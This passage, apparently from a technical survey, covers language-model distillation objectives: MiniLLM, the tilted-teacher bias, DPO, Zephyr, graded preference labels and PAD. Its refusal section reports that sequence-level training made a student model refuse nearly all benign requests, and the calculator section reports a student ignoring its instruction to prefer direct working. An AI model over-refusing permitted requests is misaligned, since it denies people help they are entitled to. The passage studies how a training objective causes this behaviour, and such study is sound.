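These devices make MiniLLM much closer to token-level distillation than one would expect from its objective. The single-step part is the token-level reverse KL over the full vocabulary, computed on text that the student mostly wrote. Later tokens contribute only the average of their log-ratios, not the sum. The device that helped most was therefore the one that reduced the influence of later tokens, and the resulting update no longer follows the gradient of the whole-response reverse KL.

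### MiniLLM's results

For the main experiments, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned each teacher on about 12,500 instructions with human-written answers, then distilled it into smaller models of the same family. GPT-4 scored each student answer and a reference answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the students' total score as a percentage of the references' total on three instruction sets, Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna.

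| Training method | OPT, 1.3B student: Dolly / SelfInst / Vicuna | LLaMA, 7B student: Dolly / SelfInst / Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human answers | 52.6 / 37.7 / 40.5 | 73.0 / 69.2 / 61.6 |
| Word-level distillation | 52.7 / 36.0 / 40.8 | 73.7 / 70.5 / 62.7 |
| SeqKD | 51.0 / 36.6 / 42.6 | 73.6 / 71.5 / 62.6 |
| MiniLLM | 60.7 / 47.0 / 50.6 | 76.4 / 73.1 / 64.1 |
| Teacher (13B) | 70.3 / 56.1 / 58.0 | 79.0 / 75.5 / 65.1 |

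MiniLLM beat the next-best method by 8 to 9 points with the small OPT student, whose teacher was ten times its size, and by 1.4 to 2.7 points with the LLaMA student. Volunteers who compared LLaMA answers on SelfInst also preferred those of the MiniLLM student to the other students' answers, and found them about as good as the teacher's.

Other measurements suggest that the student benefited from training on its own text. The excess error from continuing their own writing kept growing with response length for the methods that trained on fixed text, while for MiniLLM it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens. MiniLLM had no clear advantage on instructions whose reference answers had five tokens or fewer, where errors have little room to build up. Its confidence was also more reliable. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the average gap between confidence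 and accuracy was 0.10 for MiniLLM, compared with 0.19 for word-level distillation and 0.24 for SeqKD.

This is good evidence for the complete method, but not for the whole-response objective alone. All the competing methods trained on text that a person or the teacher wrote, and none used reverse KL. Gu and colleagues did not compare MiniLLM with a student that trained on its own text at the token level, so the gains could have come entirely from the parts the two approaches share.

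### Why the student aims at a different teacher

Strauss and colleagues made that comparison in November 2026, starting with the mathematics. The altered teacher described earlier follows from the chain rule in two steps. With D(v) again standing for the reverse KL over everything that would follow token v, the reverse KL from a given prefix to the end of the response is:

Σ q(v) · [ln(q(v)/p(v)) + D(v)]

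The logits at this prefix determine q(v), but they do not affect D(v), which depends only on what the two models do at later prefixes. When adjusting these logits, we can therefore treat D(v) as a constant and move it inside the logarithm:

Σ q(v) · ln( q(v) / [p(v) · exp(−D(v))] )

Apart from a constant, this is the token-level reverse KL between the student and the altered teacher, which Strauss and colleagues call the tilted teacher. The tilt causes the future agreement bias. The result holds for any network because it describes the gradient with respect to the logits.

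The tilt can be very large because D(v) adds up over all the later tokens. In the empty-response example, the teacher gives a 1% probability to ending the response immediately and 99% to starting an answer. After an answer begins, D is 10, and exp(−10) is about 1/22,000. The weights become 0.01 for stopping and 0.000045 for answering, so the tilted teacher stops immediately 99.6% of the time.

This explains the short outputs that Gu and colleagues had to counter, because a response adds no more disagreement between student and teacher once it ends. It also explains the repetition, because the two models agree closely once a loop has started. A sequence-level update can push the student into a loop, whereas in the token-level loops that Fu and colleagues found, the teacher only failed to steer the student out.

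The tilt also reverses the order in which the student learns the positions in a response. Nothing follows the last token, so D is zero there and the student's target is the real teacher from the start of training. The target for the second-to-last token matches the real teacher only once any mismatch at the last position doesn't depend on which token comes before it. The same holds at each earlier position, so the student tends to match the teacher at the end of a response first and at the beginning last. In token-level training, the target is the real teacher at every position, and the student usually learns the early positions first because more of its responses pass through each early prefix.

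The reversed order matters because the first few tokens often determine what kind of response follows, such as whether the student answers or refuses, or which method it tries. Under the sequence-level objective, the targets for these tokens are the most distorted at the start of training.

### A small tree, worked by hand

Strauss and colleagues study the problem in a task simple enough that the results can be calculated. The student starts at the root of a binary tree and makes L choices between A (left) and B (right). Only one path, AAA…A, reaches the goal. The teacher has an error rate δ, so it chooses A with probability 1 − δ at the root and everywhere in the left half of the tree. If the first choice was B, the goal is out of reach, and the teacher picks between A and B at random.

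Let δ be 0.1, and let the student start by giving A and B equal probability everywhere. After a first B, the student and teacher behave identically, so D(B) = 0. After a first A, the student chooses 50–50 while the teacher chooses 90–10, and the reverse KL at each position is:

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511

There are L − 1 positions left, so D(A) = 0.511 · (L − 1). Since exp(−0.511) = 0.6, each remaining position multiplies the weight of A by 0.6. The tilted weights at the root are 0.9 × 0.6^(L−1) for A, the correct branch, and 0.1 for B:

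| Length L | Weight of A (correct) | Weight of B (wrong) | Tilted teacher's probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.1 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.194 | 0.1 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.117 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 6 | 0.070 | 0.1 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 15 | 0.0007 | 0.1 | 0.7% |

At length 6, the first sequence-level update instead makes the student less likely to choose A at the root, although the teacher still chooses it 90% of the time. A token-level update moves the student towards 90% at every length.

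In principle, the mistake corrects itself. Suppose the student at length 6 has learned to choose A 80% of the time after a first A. The mismatch at each of those positions is then only 0.044, and the tilted teacher's probability for A at the root is back up to 88%. But the student can learn this only from responses that start with A, and the early updates have made it write fewer of them. The less often it starts with A, the more slowly it learns what to do afterwards, and the longer the tilt lasts.

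### An exponential gap

With a fixed error rate of 0.1, even the teacher seldom reaches the goal in a deep tree. Strauss and colleagues therefore set the error rate δ to exp(−L) in their theorem, which makes the teacher's success rate approach 100% as the tree gets deeper. This choice also strengthens the bias, because a near-certain teacher differs sharply from a student that picks at random. The mismatch at each position grows roughly as L/2, and D(A) as L²/2, while the teacher's preference for A at the root, measured in log-odds, is only about L.

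The theorem compares how many steps of gradient descent each objective needs before the student finds the correct path with probability at least 1 − ε. With a learning rate of η:

Sequence-level: at least exp(ηL²/16) steps

Token-level: at most about L + 16L · ln(4L)/η + 16L/(ηε) steps

For fixed η and ε, the time needed is exponential in L² for the sequence-level objective and at most proportional to L · ln L for the token-level one. The token-level bound holds for forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, none of which lowers the probability of the correct first choice. The sequence-level objective raises the probability of the wrong first choice to at least 1 − exp(−ηL²/8) in a single step.

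For example, with η = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem applies at depths of 36 or more. At depth 36, token-level training needs at most 8,659 steps, while sequence-level training needs at least exp(81), or about 10^35.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and a student that can copy the teacher perfectly, so the gap does not come from noise or from a student that is too simple. But its other assumptions are far from real training. The student has separate adjustable logits for every prefix, so nothing it learns in one part of the tree helps in another. The student also starts out uniform, and the teacher's error rate shrinks exponentially with depth. The calculation with δ = 0.1 shows the same bias, but D(A) grows in proportion to L in that case instead of L², so the theorem does not cover it.

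Strauss and colleagues also trained a small transformer with about 39,000 parameters on a tree of depth 15, with δ = 0.0001. Early in sequence-level training, the model assigned nearly all its probability to the wrong first choice. It recovered only after matching the teacher at the later positions, as the theory predicts. With token-level training, it quickly reached the teacher's success rate. Estimating the token-level reverse KL from only the sampled token gave similar results.

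The transformer made the predicted mistake but recovered within the 300-step run, so it did not need an exponential number of steps. Recovery may have been faster because the network shares parameters across prefixes, or because Adam, the optimiser Strauss and colleagues used, rescales very small gradients. For real models, the direction of the early mistake is therefore a more useful prediction than its duration.

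### Refusing harmless requests

Refusals are a good place to look for this mistake because they are short and formulaic. After the first few words of a refusal, the student and teacher predict similar continuations. A helpful answer, by contrast, can be hundreds of tokens long and take many forms.

Strauss and colleagues took 6,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and benign requests. Half of the prompts were benign. Half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones imitated the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Each prompt included an instruction to refuse if the model considered the request unsafe. The researchers trained a Qwen3-1.7B student with a Qwen3-8B teacher for 376 steps with each objective, using three random seeds. A GPT-5.6 model judged which responses were refusals.

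The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests, but after sequence-level training the student refused nearly all requests, both benign and harmful. Safety accuracy counts refused harmful requests and answered benign ones as correct, so a student that refuses everything gets only half of these prompts right. The student's safety accuracy fell below its starting level. Token-level training moved the student towards the teacher with all three divergences. The student refused fewer benign requests and more harmful ones, and its safety accuracy improved substantially. The results were the same on separate test prompts.

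By a rough calculation, even a slight disagreement on each token can cancel the teacher's preference for answering. The teacher's odds of answering a benign request are 82.5 to 17.5, or log-odds of 1.55. If an answer is 500 tokens longer than a refusal, an average reverse KL of just over 0.003 on each extra token adds up to 1.55. A student almost five times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to match it that closely.

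Letting the models reason before responding only delayed the problem. With reasoning turned on, the teacher refused 7.5% of benign requests, but the sequence-level student eventually refused nearly all of them. It sometimes refused immediately after its reasoning ended with the conclusion that the request was safe. The varied text of the reasoning did not prevent these refusals, because the choice between answering and refusing comes up again when the reasoning ends.

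The result also held with Gemma-3-4B as the student and Gemma-3-27B as the teacher. With the original prompt, the teacher refused 32% of benign requests and the student only 10%, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have refused more than the original student. Strauss and colleagues reworded the prompt so that the student refused 19.5% before training and the teacher 12%. Sequence-level training again led to over-refusal, even though copying the teacher should now have reduced refusals.

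This is strong evidence that plain sequence-level training can cause over-refusal, because the experiment covered two model families and a mechanism predicted the result. The evidence is weaker for MiniLLM, because Strauss and colleagues used the gradient estimate without any of Gu and colleagues' modifications. Length normalisation should weaken the bias considerably, since it replaces the sum of the later log-ratios with their average. Nobody appears to have repeated the refusal experiment with it.

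Methods that only reduce noise would not remove the future agreement bias, because that bias is part of the exact gradient. Zhang suggests one such method as a hypothesis and calls it GAE-OPD. It would train a separate model to predict the sum of the later log-ratios, and good predictions would make the sequence-level estimate less noisy.

Strauss and colleagues expect the same trouble wherever a short stock response competes with a longer and better one. Their example is a student that should answer a factual question if it knows the answer and otherwise say "I don't know". Sequence-level training might teach it to give that second response far too often, though they have not tested this.

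### When the bias helps

The same bias is useful if the responses the two models agree on are also good. Strauss and colleagues show this by keeping the same teacher and student but changing the tree task so that every path starting with B also counts as a success. Sequence-level training still sends the student to B in the first step, and the student now succeeds immediately. Token-level training keeps steering the student towards the difficult path that the teacher prefers, so the student needs more steps to succeed.

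This advantage is temporary because the sequence-level objective reaches its minimum only when the student matches the teacher, which almost never chooses B. With more training, the student should eventually move back to A, and its success rate may fall during that shift if it has not yet learned the rest of the path that follows A. To keep the advantage, a developer would have to stop training at the right time.

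An arithmetic experiment shows the same effect in language models. Strauss and colleagues gave the Qwen3 student and teacher 6,000 generated problems. The models could work out each answer themselves or pass the problem to a calculator by writing a one-line command. They were told to prefer working out the answer directly and to use the calculator when this risked an error. The teacher used the calculator in 7.2% of its responses.

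After sequence-level training, the student used the calculator for nearly every problem. Once a response starts with the calculator command, the model only has to copy out the expression, and both models do that in the same way. The student's accuracy rose to almost 100%, higher than its teacher's. The token-level students used the calculator less, as the teacher did, and their accuracy remained much lower. The two Gemma models gave similar results.

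The student scored high because it departed from its teacher's habits and ignored the instruction to prefer direct working. As in the refusal result, it gave a formulaic response, but here that response happened to be the right one. Strauss and colleagues had included the instruction to keep the teacher from using the calculator too often, because otherwise any of the objectives would have taught the student to use it. A developer who wants a student to rely on a calculator can therefore start with a teacher that does, and use token-level training.

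The case for the sequence-level objective may be stronger when the student cannot copy its teacher, because this objective lets the student avoid methods it cannot finish. Strauss and colleagues cite a proof by Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) that token-level training can settle on a worse solution than sequence-level training in a simple two-step problem of this kind.

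## Binary and graded preferences between responses

The methods so far train the student to copy the teacher's text or match its probabilities. A teacher can also act as an annotator, reading two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. The responses can come from any model. The developer needs only the teacher's choice, so a black-box teacher is enough.

### From a choice to a loss

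Training on choices requires a model of how the quality of two responses leads to a choice between them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each response y a reward r(y) and sets:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 98% for a gap of 4.

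The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to a collection of choices. It then trains the student to maximise:

Average reward − β · KL(student, reference)

The reference is normally the student as it was before this stage, and β controls how far training can move away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two steps into one. They started from the known solution to this problem, in which the best student has the probabilities:

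q(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, but solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln(q(y)/ref(y)) + β · ln Z, and the Z term is the same for both responses to a prompt. It therefore cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference. With y⁺ for the winning response and y⁻ for the losing one, the result is the DPO loss:

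Margin = β · [ln(q(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) − ln(q(y⁻)/ref(y⁻))]

Loss = −ln σ(margin)

Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both in proportion to 1 − σ(margin), so pairs that the student already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

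A margin adds up small changes across all the tokens in both responses. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a margin of 1 means that the odds of the winner against the loser have grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, since the start of training. If both responses have 200 tokens, each token's log-probability has to change by only 0.025 on average.

DPO is closely related to the whole-response reverse KL of the previous section, because maximising the reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the student to the solution above. If β is 1 and the reward is ln(p(y)/ref(y)), that solution is the teacher itself. DPO avoids the noisy policy gradient, but it trains off-policy.

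### Zephyr

In *Zephyr* (October 2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues made early use of DPO for distillation. They fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. For the preference stage they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models and ratings from GPT-4. The response with the highest average rating became the winner, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the loser. GPT-4's ratings were graded, but DPO used only which response in each pair was the winner.

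The finished model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, which was ten times larger and had trained on human feedback. To see what the preference stage added, Tunstall and colleagues compared four shorter training runs:

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogues, then on the winning responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
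| Fine-tuning on dialogues, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO did much better than further fine-tuning on the same winning responses, so the student seems to have benefited from seeing the losing responses too. The gain over fine-tuning on dialogues alone is less certain. On AlpacaEval it is 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, though Tunstall and colleagues describe it as large on both benchmarks. The main limitation they name is that GPT-4 both rated the training responses and judged the benchmarks. DPO alone failed because the model never properly learned the chat format.

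### Assuming that the teacher's response is better

Annotation requires the teacher to read every pair. *PLaD* (2024) skips this by sampling one response from the teacher and one from the student, and assuming that the teacher's is better. DPKD (direct preference knowledge distillation, 2024) also treats teacher text as preferred over student text. Some of these labels will be wrong, since a student sometimes gives the better answer.

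Labels of this kind record only who wrote each response, but over many pairs they can still convey the teacher's whole distribution. Suppose a developer uses them with the DPO loss, and the losing responses come from the reference model. A student that can represent any distribution would then end up with probabilities proportional to:

ref(y) · (p(y)/ref(y))^(1/β)

With β = 1, the best student matches the teacher exactly. With a smaller β, it overshoots the teacher. In the two-token example from earlier, the student starts by giving each of the four responses 25%, and the teacher gives AB 81%. The best student gives AB 98% with β = 0.5 and almost 100% with β = 0.1. Real training stops long before this point, but at the usual small values of β, the optimum is not a copy of the teacher.

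*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, May 2026) applies the same pairing without a stronger model. The teacher is the student's starting checkpoint with extra context in its prompt, such as a worked solution to the problem. At each step, the student and teacher both answer a problem, and a DPO-style loss treats the teacher's answer as the preferred one. The loss also uses the teacher, instead of the original student, as its reference.

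Yu and colleagues argue that this objective aims to surpass the teacher by shifting the teacher's distribution towards responses with higher reward. However, the training data contain no measure of reward. If the student matched the teacher exactly, winning and losing responses would come from the same distribution and the average update would be zero. Training can therefore settle on a copy of the teacher.

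The experiments are more useful because they compare preference pairs with token-level forward KL towards the same kind of teacher, with the same optimiser settings. The mathematics score is the average accuracy on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 competitions.

| Qwen3 student | Mathematics: before / token-level KL / preference pairs | Tool use: before / token-level KL / preference pairs |
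|---|---|---|
| 8B | 61.5 / 64.2 / 65.2 | 61.3 / 65.6 / 72.0 |
| 4B | 60.9 / 63.5 / 64.0 | 45.7 / 53.9 / 60.6 |
| 1.7B | 37.3 / 43.2 / 44.3 | 36.9 / 37.2 / 44.7 |

Training on one bit of preference per pair of responses worked at least as well as training on the teacher's full distribution at every token. The advantage in mathematics is small, and the tool-use test has only 94 examples, so each gap there amounts to six or seven examples. The table uses the final checkpoint, at step 500, but on AIME 2025 the token-level student peaked early and then declined, so stopping at its peak would probably give a smaller difference. The preference method trains on both the teacher's and the student's text, whereas the token-level method uses only the student's.

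The decline may come from copying a teacher that already has the answer and little need to explore. On 11 hard AIME problems, the teacher's responses averaged 41% of the length of the original student's. The student's responses averaged 45% of their original length after token-level training and 67% after preference training.

Yu and colleagues also tried a larger teacher, Qwen3-14B, with the 4-billion-parameter student. In that comparison, the student averaged 63.6 on mathematics with the larger teacher and 63.7 with the self-teacher. They did not run the token-level method with the larger teacher, so the results do not show which signal works better with a stronger teacher.

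### What a binary label discards

*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different team from MiniLLM's) contrasts pairs in which the better response is only slightly more informative with pairs in which the worse response contains harmful content. Both kinds of pair get the same binary label.

Suppose the teacher's rewards differ by 0.2 in the first pair and by 4 in the second, which gives Bradley–Terry probabilities, or soft labels, of 0.55 and 0.98. Suppose the student's margin is 1 in both pairs, so it gives each preferred response a probability of 0.73. A binary label sets the target to 1, so DPO raises both margins in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. With soft labels as targets, DPO lowers the first margin in proportion to 0.55 − 0.73 = −0.18 and raises the second in proportion to 0.98 − 0.73 = 0.25. The binary label therefore moves the student's probability for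 the first pair further from the teacher's 0.55.

This error arises because annotators usually pick the higher-scoring response every time. If the teacher instead sampled its choice, picking the better response in the close pair 55% of the time, one-bit labels would give an average force of 0.55 × 0.27 − 0.45 × 0.73 = −0.18, the same as the soft label. SeqKD has the same problem when it uses beam search instead of sampling.

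A target of 1 also requires an infinite reward gap, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) examines what this can do to a student that can adjust the probability of each response separately, using a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. The DPO loss is then lowest when every losing response has a probability of zero and every winning one has any probability above zero. The student could therefore minimize the loss while moving nearly all of its probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

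A milder form of this can occur during ordinary training. If the winner's probability falls to a hundredth of its starting value and the loser's falls to a millionth, the loss still goes down. Changing β affects how quickly the student approaches the extreme solution but does not remove it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a way to avoid this overfitting without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. IPO pulls every pair towards the same finite margin, so it still does not distinguish pairs of similar quality from pairs with a clear winner.

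### Different losses for the same score

There are several ways to put a graded score into the loss. The most direct, conservative DPO, uses the soft label s as the target probability:

Loss = −s · ln σ(margin) − (1 − s) · ln σ(−margin)

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead multiplies the margin by 2s − 1, which is close to 0 for an even pair and close to 1 for a clear one:

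Loss = −ln σ((2s − 1) · margin)

Fisch and colleagues use the reward gap itself and minimise the squared difference:

Loss = (reward gap − margin)²

The figures below show how each loss pushes on the student's margin for the two pairs above when that margin is 1. The squared-loss figures omit a constant factor of 2.

| Loss | Reward gap of 0.2 | Reward gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary DPO | +0.27 | +0.27 |
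| Conservative DPO | −0.18 | +0.25 |
| Geometric averaging | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Squared difference | −0.8 | +3.0 |

Conservative DPO and the squared loss both train the student to match the teacher's strength of preference. Geometric averaging still trains the student to favor every winner, but gives less weight to pairs the teacher rates as nearly equal.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* compared the first three losses with a large PaLM 2 model as teacher and a small one as student. The teacher saw both responses, and the software read the probabilities it gave to the tokens "(1)" and "(2)" as its answer. Averaging over both orders of the responses gave the soft label, and rounding that gave the binary one, so all the losses used the same judgments. These are the students' win rates against the teacher's own responses:

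| Data | Binary DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Everyday plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |

Adding grades in the most obvious way therefore made the student worse on three of these four datasets. It also made the student worse, by 10 and 16 points, on two further versions of the planning data that had more close pairs. Yet conservative DPO predicted which response the teacher would prefer best of the three methods.

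The paper's explanation is that predicting preferences and writing good responses are different goals. The tests used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. If the reference model very often produces a mediocre kind of response, a student that learns exactly the right reward gaps may still give that response the highest probability. Binary DPO keeps widening the gaps beyond their correct values, which can help make the better response the most likely one.

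That account fits the results, although the evidence has gaps. The teacher that labelled the data also wrote the baseline responses and judged the win rates. Geometric averaging worked best with a β of 0.3 on the planning data, three times the best value for DPO, so part of its benefit depends on tuning. Which response is most likely would also matter less to a user who samples at a higher temperature.

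### Distilling a reward model

A developer who has only binary labels can obtain graded scores by training a reward model on those labels. Because the model fits many pairs with one set of parameters, it will usually give similar responses similar rewards. Fisch and colleagues trained such a model, computed its rewards for the training pairs in advance, and trained the student with the squared loss. They prove that, given enough varied pairs, this leads to the same student as reinforcement learning with that reward.

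Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries, using training data deliberately biased by length. They used a separate "oracle" reward model to relabel human preference data and later to evaluate the results. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Clearly longer summaries won 61% of the time in the full data, so a set in which short summaries usually win biases the trained model toward short summaries.

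When the longer summary was preferred in half of the training pairs or fewer, every version of reward-model distillation did significantly better than DPO and IPO. The best version used five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. At each step it trained the student to match whichever reward model was closest to the student's current preferences, and it penalised the student for moving away from the reference model. The chosen reward model often had the opposite length bias to the student's training data, which probably explains why this helped.

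The advantage almost disappeared on ordinary helpfulness data. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the five-model version won 65.8% of comparisons against the student before preference training, the single-model version won 65.6% and DPO won 64.2%. In a direct comparison, the single-model version and DPO each won 48.2% of the time.

The reward models started from the same small model as the students and learned from the same preference data, so the benefit of their grades came from smoothing out flawed labels rather than from a stronger teacher's knowledge. A stronger teacher's scores might help more.

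### PAD and the full distribution over rankings

Gu and colleagues' method, PAD (preference-aligned distillation), uses a teacher's grades for several responses at once. It has four steps:

1. The student writes four responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8.
2. Each model assigns each response a reward, equal to the average log-probability it gives to the response's tokens.
3. The teacher's rewards go through a calibration step, which brings in the teacher's explicit judgment of the responses.
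4. The software converts each model's rewards into a probability for every possible ranking of the responses, and trains the student to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions.

The reward in step 2 comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. If a model's logits are treated as the long-term value of each token, the implied token rewards add up to the response's log-probability plus a constant. This constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when those responses are compared. Dividing by the response's length is an extra choice. Without it, each additional token would lower the reward.

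Log-probability is a poor measure of quality, however. "Pros and cons" means the same as "cons and pros", but a model finds the first far more likely. For the calibration, the teacher therefore sees all four responses as the options in a multiple-choice question, and the software reads the probability of each option's letter. The final reward is:

Calibrated reward = 0.2 · average log-probability + 0.8 · ln(probability of the letter)

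Step 4 uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. It picks the first-placed response with a probability proportional to exp(β · reward), then the second from those that remain, and so on. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have weights of 6, 3 and 1. The ranking A, B, C has a probability of 6/10 × 3/4 = 45%, and the others are:

| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
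|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 45% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 7% | 3% |

A simpler version of PAD trains only on the most likely ranking, as if its probability were 100%. Comparing the two versions isolates the value of graded preferences better than comparing PAD with DPO, because DPO also uses a reference model and only two responses per prompt.

Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways and eight in 40,320, so Gu and colleagues split larger samples into rounds of four. Two rounds of four took 12% less computing time than one round of eight and produced a slightly better student.

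The main experiment distilled a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model into a 2-billion-parameter one. A second experiment used Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The DPO baseline also used the student's responses, taking the best and worst of the four according to the teacher's multiple-choice probabilities.

| Training | Gemma: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Gemma: Arena-Hard | Gemma: GSM8K | Llama: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
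|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 39.5 | 37.6 | 51.6 | 27.8 |
| Token-level distillation | 41.7 | 52.4 | 54.4 | 29.1 |
| SeqKD | 42.9 | 54.9 | 55.7 | 29.5 |
| MiniLLM | 43.0 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 43.8 | 57.4 | 57.1 | 31.4 |
| PAD, single ranking | 46.1 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 32.7 |
| PAD, distribution over rankings | 49.6 | 60.0 | 59.3 | 33.6 |
| Teacher | 55.3 | 61.2 | 87.4 | 37.0 |

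The paper's headline improvement of more than 20% is relative to the student before distillation. Compared with DPO, the relative gain on AlpacaEval is 13% for Gemma and 7% for Llama.

### How much the grades contribute

For the Gemma student, replacing a single ranking with the full distribution added 3.5 points on AlpacaEval, but only 0.9 on Arena-Hard and 0.2 on GSM8K. For the Llama student, it added 0.9 on AlpacaEval. With 805 prompts, sampling error on AlpacaEval is between one and two points, so only the 3.5-point gain stands out. A further test with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma teacher gave 53.3 for the single ranking and 56.0 for the distribution, which is some evidence of a real but modest effect.

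The calibration step matters more. Without it, the Gemma scores fall to 40.4 for the single ranking and 41.6 for the distribution, both below DPO's 43.8. So the teacher's average log-probabilities are of little use as grades on their own, and most of PAD's gain depends on having the teacher compare the responses. The distribution version also scored lower, 44.1 instead of 49.6, when Gu and colleagues asked separately whether each response was correct instead of using a multiple-choice question.

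The choice of teacher had the largest effect. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as its teacher, the Llama student scored 49.4 with DPO and 52.0 with PAD. With the Llama teacher, it had scored 31.4 and 33.6. Changing the teacher raised the score by about 18 points, compared with two or three for switching from DPO to PAD.

The win rates also call for caution. The judge for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard was Llama 3.1 70B, so the scores are not comparable with those from the usual GPT-4 Turbo judge. Llama 3.1 70B's judgments match human preferences about as often as GPT-4's do, but it belongs to the same family as the teacher and student in the Llama experiment. The Gemma experiment does not have this problem.

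Longer answers may also have contributed. The Gemma student's uncorrected win rate after PAD was 59.5%, far above its teacher's 42.5%, but its length-controlled score was lower than the teacher's. The DPO student showed a similar gap between the two measures. The Gemma teacher's multiple-choice answers favoured the longer of two responses 65% of the time, which could have taught the students to write longer answers.

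### When one bit is the better choice

Binary labels need only text and a simple question, whereas PAD needs the teacher's token probabilities. A black-box teacher can still give graded scores. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists ways to get them, including asking the judge the same question several times and averaging its answers, or asking it for a numerical score. Repeating the question takes more compute, and a model's numerical scores may not be on a consistent scale, even when it scores against a rubric.

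Rescaling the rewards doesn't change binary labels, which depend only on which response scored higher, but it can change graded labels a lot. Suppose the reward gaps in the earlier example are ten times too small, at 0.02 and 0.4. The soft labels are then 0.505 and 0.60, so conservative DPO lowers the student's margin in both pairs, including the one in which the teacher strongly preferred the winner. If the gaps are ten times too large, the labels are 0.88 and almost 1, and most of the difference between them disappears.

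Graded labels are more useful when many pairs are close in quality, which is likely when a single student writes all the responses. For a close pair, a binary label may reflect little more than the order in which the judge saw the responses. A developer can get a rough grade by asking the judge twice, with the order swapped the second time, and labeling the pair 0.5 or leaving it out if the answers disagree.

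Even a perfectly calibrated grade still covers a whole response, whereas ADPA and TVKD use a preference-trained teacher to score individual tokens.

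## Token-level rewards from a preference-trained teacher

A preference label covers a whole response, but training on many such labels changes a model's probabilities for individual tokens. Comparing the probabilities before and after training shows which tokens the model has come to favour at each prefix. A student can use these differences as a reward for every token, without anyone having to label individual tokens.

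### Reading a log-ratio as an advantage

The method needs two versions of one teacher. The reference teacher has had ordinary fine-tuning, and the DPO teacher is the same model after further training on preference pairs. At a given prefix, the score of token v is:

A(v) = β · ln(DPO teacher's probability of v / reference teacher's probability of v)

Here β is the coefficient from the DPO loss. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens:

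| Token | Reference teacher | DPO teacher | Log-ratio | A(v) with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.018 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.41 | +0.041 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 | −0.069 |

The first token is still the DPO teacher's most likely choice, so a student that copied this teacher would write it most often. But the second token has the highest score, because preference training made it more likely and the first less likely.

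Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed why this score can count as an advantage. They gave each token its own reward and charged the model a KL penalty at every token for moving away from the reference. Let Q(v) be the total reward from choosing v and then continuing as well as possible, and let V be the value of the prefix before the choice. The best policy has the same form as DPO's solution for whole responses:

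p*(v) = ref(v) · exp((Q(v) − V)/β)

Taking logarithms gives β · ln(p*(v)/ref(v)) = Q(v) − V, which is the advantage. When the advantages are summed over a complete response, the values of the intermediate prefixes cancel, leaving the response's total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so its value cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss. Training on whole-response preferences therefore fits token advantages implicitly.

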